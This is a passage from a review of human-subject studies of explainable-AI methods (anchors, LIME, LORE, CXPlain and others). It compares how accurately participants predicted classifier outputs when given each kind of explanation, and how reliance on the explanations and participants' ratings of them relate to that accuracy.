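Precision with anchors was 93% or more in every case except after the second anchor on the adult dataset. With LIME it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, and for the first photograph it was lower than with no explanation. The students were faster with anchors in all six comparisons. On adult, they took 13 seconds per prediction after one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. If these times include the questions they declined to answer, part of the difference may be because students can quickly see that a rule doesn't apply and decline.

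Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME, but they too did better with anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights, especially when they had seen several explanations.

These percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with 13 students per method answering ten questions each, so the 100% on the adult dataset comes from about 56 predictions.

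### What the option to abstain changes

In contrast to the precision figures, the last two columns of the table show that the students made more correct predictions with LIME than with anchors in all six comparisons. They also made more wrong predictions with LIME in five of the six, and about as many in the sixth. After one explanation on the adult dataset, LIME users got 61 of every 100 questions right and 28 wrong, while anchor users got 43 right and none wrong, and left 57 unanswered.

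Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. For the adult dataset after one explanation, the anchor is better if the harm from a mistake is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct prediction. After two explanations, mistakes are equally common with both methods, and LIME is better however harmful they are. An engineer deciding whether it is safe to rely on a model would probably accept many unanswered questions in return for few mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues take this view, arguing that people hardly understand a model if they often think they know what it will do and are wrong.

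The students were also more reluctant to answer after seeing a single anchor than they had been with no explanation. On rcdv, the share of questions they attempted fell from 63.5% to 24.6%, and the number they got right fell by more than half. Presumably this was because the rule gave them a clear standard for when to be confident, and most rows didn't meet it.

The students may not have followed the rules as strictly as the simulated users in the same paper, however. An average anchor for the adult dataset applied to about a tenth of the test rows, but the students attempted 43% after seeing one. Either the experiment used unusually broad anchors or the students also answered some questions that the rule didn't cover.

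We can estimate how accurate the students would have been without the "I don't know" option by assuming that they would have guessed at random instead, with a 50% chance of being right. On adult, anchor users would have been more accurate after one explanation (72% to 66%) and LIME users after two (81% to 73%). On rcdv, LIME users would have been more accurate after one explanation (77% to 62%) and anchor users after two (71% to 64%). So neither method has a consistent advantage when students must answer every question.

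### A test in which everyone must answer

Hase and Bansal removed the option to abstain. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course, then trained and screened them before the tests. Ten took part a second time with a different method and dataset. After exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

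The models were neural networks that classified short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and predicted incomes from the adult data. Besides LIME and Anchors, the study tested three other methods:

- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that leads from the input to one with the opposite prediction.
- Prototype uses a model that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases, and shows the most similar case.
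- Composite combines the explanations from all four methods.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

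Hase and Bansal also balanced the data so that the model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half. Otherwise a participant could have scored well by guessing a person's real income, without knowing anything about the model. In the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed the prediction.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

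| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

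Without explanations, average accuracy was 63% for text and 71% for tabular data. Only two improvements were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Each half of the results table contains ten comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many. The study also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains could come from studying the examples twice.

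For Anchors, the results on tabular data are consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to a 14-point gain. LIME's estimated gain on the same data is about 6 points larger, but the uncertainty in that difference is more than 6 points. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that anchors help people predict a model or that LIME is better than anchors. Hase and Bansal recommend caution because the intervals are wide.

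### Why the two studies disagree

The forced answers are probably the main reason. The loan officer's anchor covers the quarter of coin-toss applicants who have both a job and savings, and she predicts all of these correctly. If she can abstain on the rest, her precision is 100%. If she has to answer and guesses at random, her accuracy is 5/8. If she assumes that the lender refuses everyone else, it is 7/8, because she gets only the applicants with a job, no savings and no debt wrong. When she has to answer every case, her score depends mostly on what she assumes about the cases the rule doesn't cover.

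In the counterfactual test, the altered text often no longer meets the anchor's condition. One review read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and the anchor for its positive classification was the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "rich" with "vibrant", among other changes, and the model's prediction became negative. The anchor gives no information about sentences without "bittersweet", and only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right. None of the other methods helped either. LIME, for example, gave small weights to the words that changed, which wrongly suggested that the prediction would stay the same.

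An anchor can still help when the altered input no longer meets its conditions, if the participant knows how the test works. Half the alterations changed the prediction, and in those cases the input never meets the conditions of an anchor with perfect precision. If the input meets them in half of the other cases, a participant who answers "same" when they are met and "changed" when they aren't will be right 75% of the time. That may be why the estimate for Anchors is higher in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

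The studies also differ in how much participants had to remember. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students to apply one or two explanations, while participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16, which some said was hard. A set of anchors chosen to cover as many inputs as possible might have worked better, but Hase and Bansal didn't use one because coverage isn't defined for two of their methods.

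Differences between the participants probably don't explain much of the difference in results, since both studies used students with some technical training. People without that training might find LIME's weights harder to use, but neither study could show this.

### Rules that describe the system perfectly

An anchor can fail in these tests because it describes the model poorly or because people can't make use of rules. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ruled out the first cause by writing the explanations by hand for an invented system, so the rules were always correct. The system advised people with diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Six factors affected its advice, each with a simple condition such as fewer than six hours of sleep, and three others had no effect.

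Each rule in this study gave the condition behind the advice and the condition that would have changed it, so it was more like LORE's rule with its counterfactual than like an anchor. One group saw these rules, a second saw two past examples (one for each kind of advice), and a third saw no explanation. The participants were healthy people who imagined they had diabetes.

In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 cases with advice and then predicted the advice for 30 new ones. They also named the factor that decided each case. The group with rules was clearly better at naming the factor than the other two groups (p < 0.001), but the groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = 0.264). People without explanations named the right factor in nearly 70% of cases, compared with 33% by chance, so the system may have been too easy to guess. In discussions afterwards,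 most participants who had received explanations said they found them difficult to apply to new cases.

In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the advice was wrong a third of the time. Participants got feedback while they were learning, so they could find out when not to trust it. Rules and examples both made them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right, and neither significantly improved their decisions. The evidence that rules had this effect is weak (p = 0.049) and depends on excluding one participant who had followed the advice in only a third of cases. The effect of examples was much clearer (p < 0.001).

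### Rules or weights

The largest recent comparison, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), suggests that the better explanation format depends on the model. It collected 27,600 responses from 340 people, who saw a decision tree, a table of linear weights or a combination of the two, each fitted to a neural network. One network classified wines as high or low quality from six chemical measurements, and the other mushrooms as edible or poisonous from six physical features. In the forward task, people predicted the network's output. In the counterfactual task, they had to change one feature so that the output would change, which is harder than predicting the effect of a given change.

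Weights were most helpful for the wines, where the features had a roughly linear effect, and rules were most helpful for the mushrooms, where they didn't. A format seems to help people more when it can describe the model accurately. People did worse on the counterfactual task than on the forward task.

Rules were also harder to remember than weights. Accuracy in the forward task fell significantly when people had to recall the tree instead of reading it. This could help explain why anchors did well with students who had seen one or two of them and poorly with those who had to remember what they had learned from 16. But Rawshan and colleagues explained each model with a single tree or set of weights that covered every input. Their participants never had to judge whether an explanation applied to a particular input, which is the problem anchors are meant to solve. A whole tree is also harder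 to remember than a single rule with two or three conditions.

### Counterfactuals and reliance

Counterfactual rules such as LORE's give ranges of values instead of a single altered input. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether such ranges help. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with help from a model. One group saw feature importance scores, another a single counterfactual house, a third a range of counterfactual values for each feature, and the fourth only the model's prediction.

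Of the three groups that saw an explanation alongside the prediction, only the group shown ranges came significantly closer to the true price than people without explanations. Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding of the model, but people can also get closer to the true price by copying a good prediction. The second part of the study tested understanding more directly by hiding the prediction and asking people what it would be, and none of the explanations made a significant difference.

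In the third part, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's. When they could see all ten features of the house, those who had seen ranges chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the control group did. The difference disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the features. People were generally more accurate when they relied on the model, so relying on it more was sensible here. The study provides little evidence on whether ranges would help someone notice a wrong prediction.

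Röber and colleagues found significant differences only in comparisons with the control group. They acknowledge in their discussion that they found none between the kinds of explanation, so their results don't support the claim in their abstract that ranges are clearly superior to the other kinds.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a study in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Their predictions were more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but no more accurate than with causal explanations, which rule-based and decision-tree systems have long used. Both kinds of explanation were easier to understand when they referred to categories rather than continuous quantities. An anchor or a LORE rule about marital status may therefore be easier to apply than one about income.

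### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations help them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For text, LIME averaged 4.8 and Anchors 3.9, although their measured effects on participants' accuracy were almost the same. For tabular data, LIME averaged 5.4 and Anchors 5.0. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving accuracy.

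They also checked whether participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output on the altered input correctly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and the interval for tables was almost the same. A small relationship is still possible, but ratings can't replace a prediction test.

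In the diabetes study, the group given rules reported understanding the system significantly better than the group given no explanations, but was no better at predicting the system's advice. Across all participants, the correlation between reported understanding and correct predictions was −0.007. *Features of Explainability* similarly found that people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted them more, but predicted equally well with both.

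Preferences aren't consistent between studies either. In a loan task described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw feature-based ones. In written comments, 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, while 6 described counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. The preference for anchors among Ribeiro's students is evidence that they found the rules convenient, which their faster answers support, but it doesn't show that they had learned more about the model.

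### LORE and CXPlain

No published study appears to have tested whether LORE's explanations help people predict a model's output. Its developers' tests measured properties such as fidelity and stability. The closest evidence comes from tests of the hand-written rules for insulin and the ranges for house prices. Neither improved people's predictions of the system's output, but both made people more willing to follow it. This willingness could do more harm with LORE, because its counterfactuals, unlike the hand-written ones, are sometimes wrong about what the black box would do.

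No such test seems to exist for CXPlain either. The results for LIME may not carry over, even though both methods produce scores. Hase and Bansal showed participants LIME's signed weights, the constant, the total and the model's predicted output, so a participant could estimate how a change would shift the total. CXPlain's scores are positive shares with no constant. They show that the job column mattered to a decision, but not whether having a job counted for or against the applicant.
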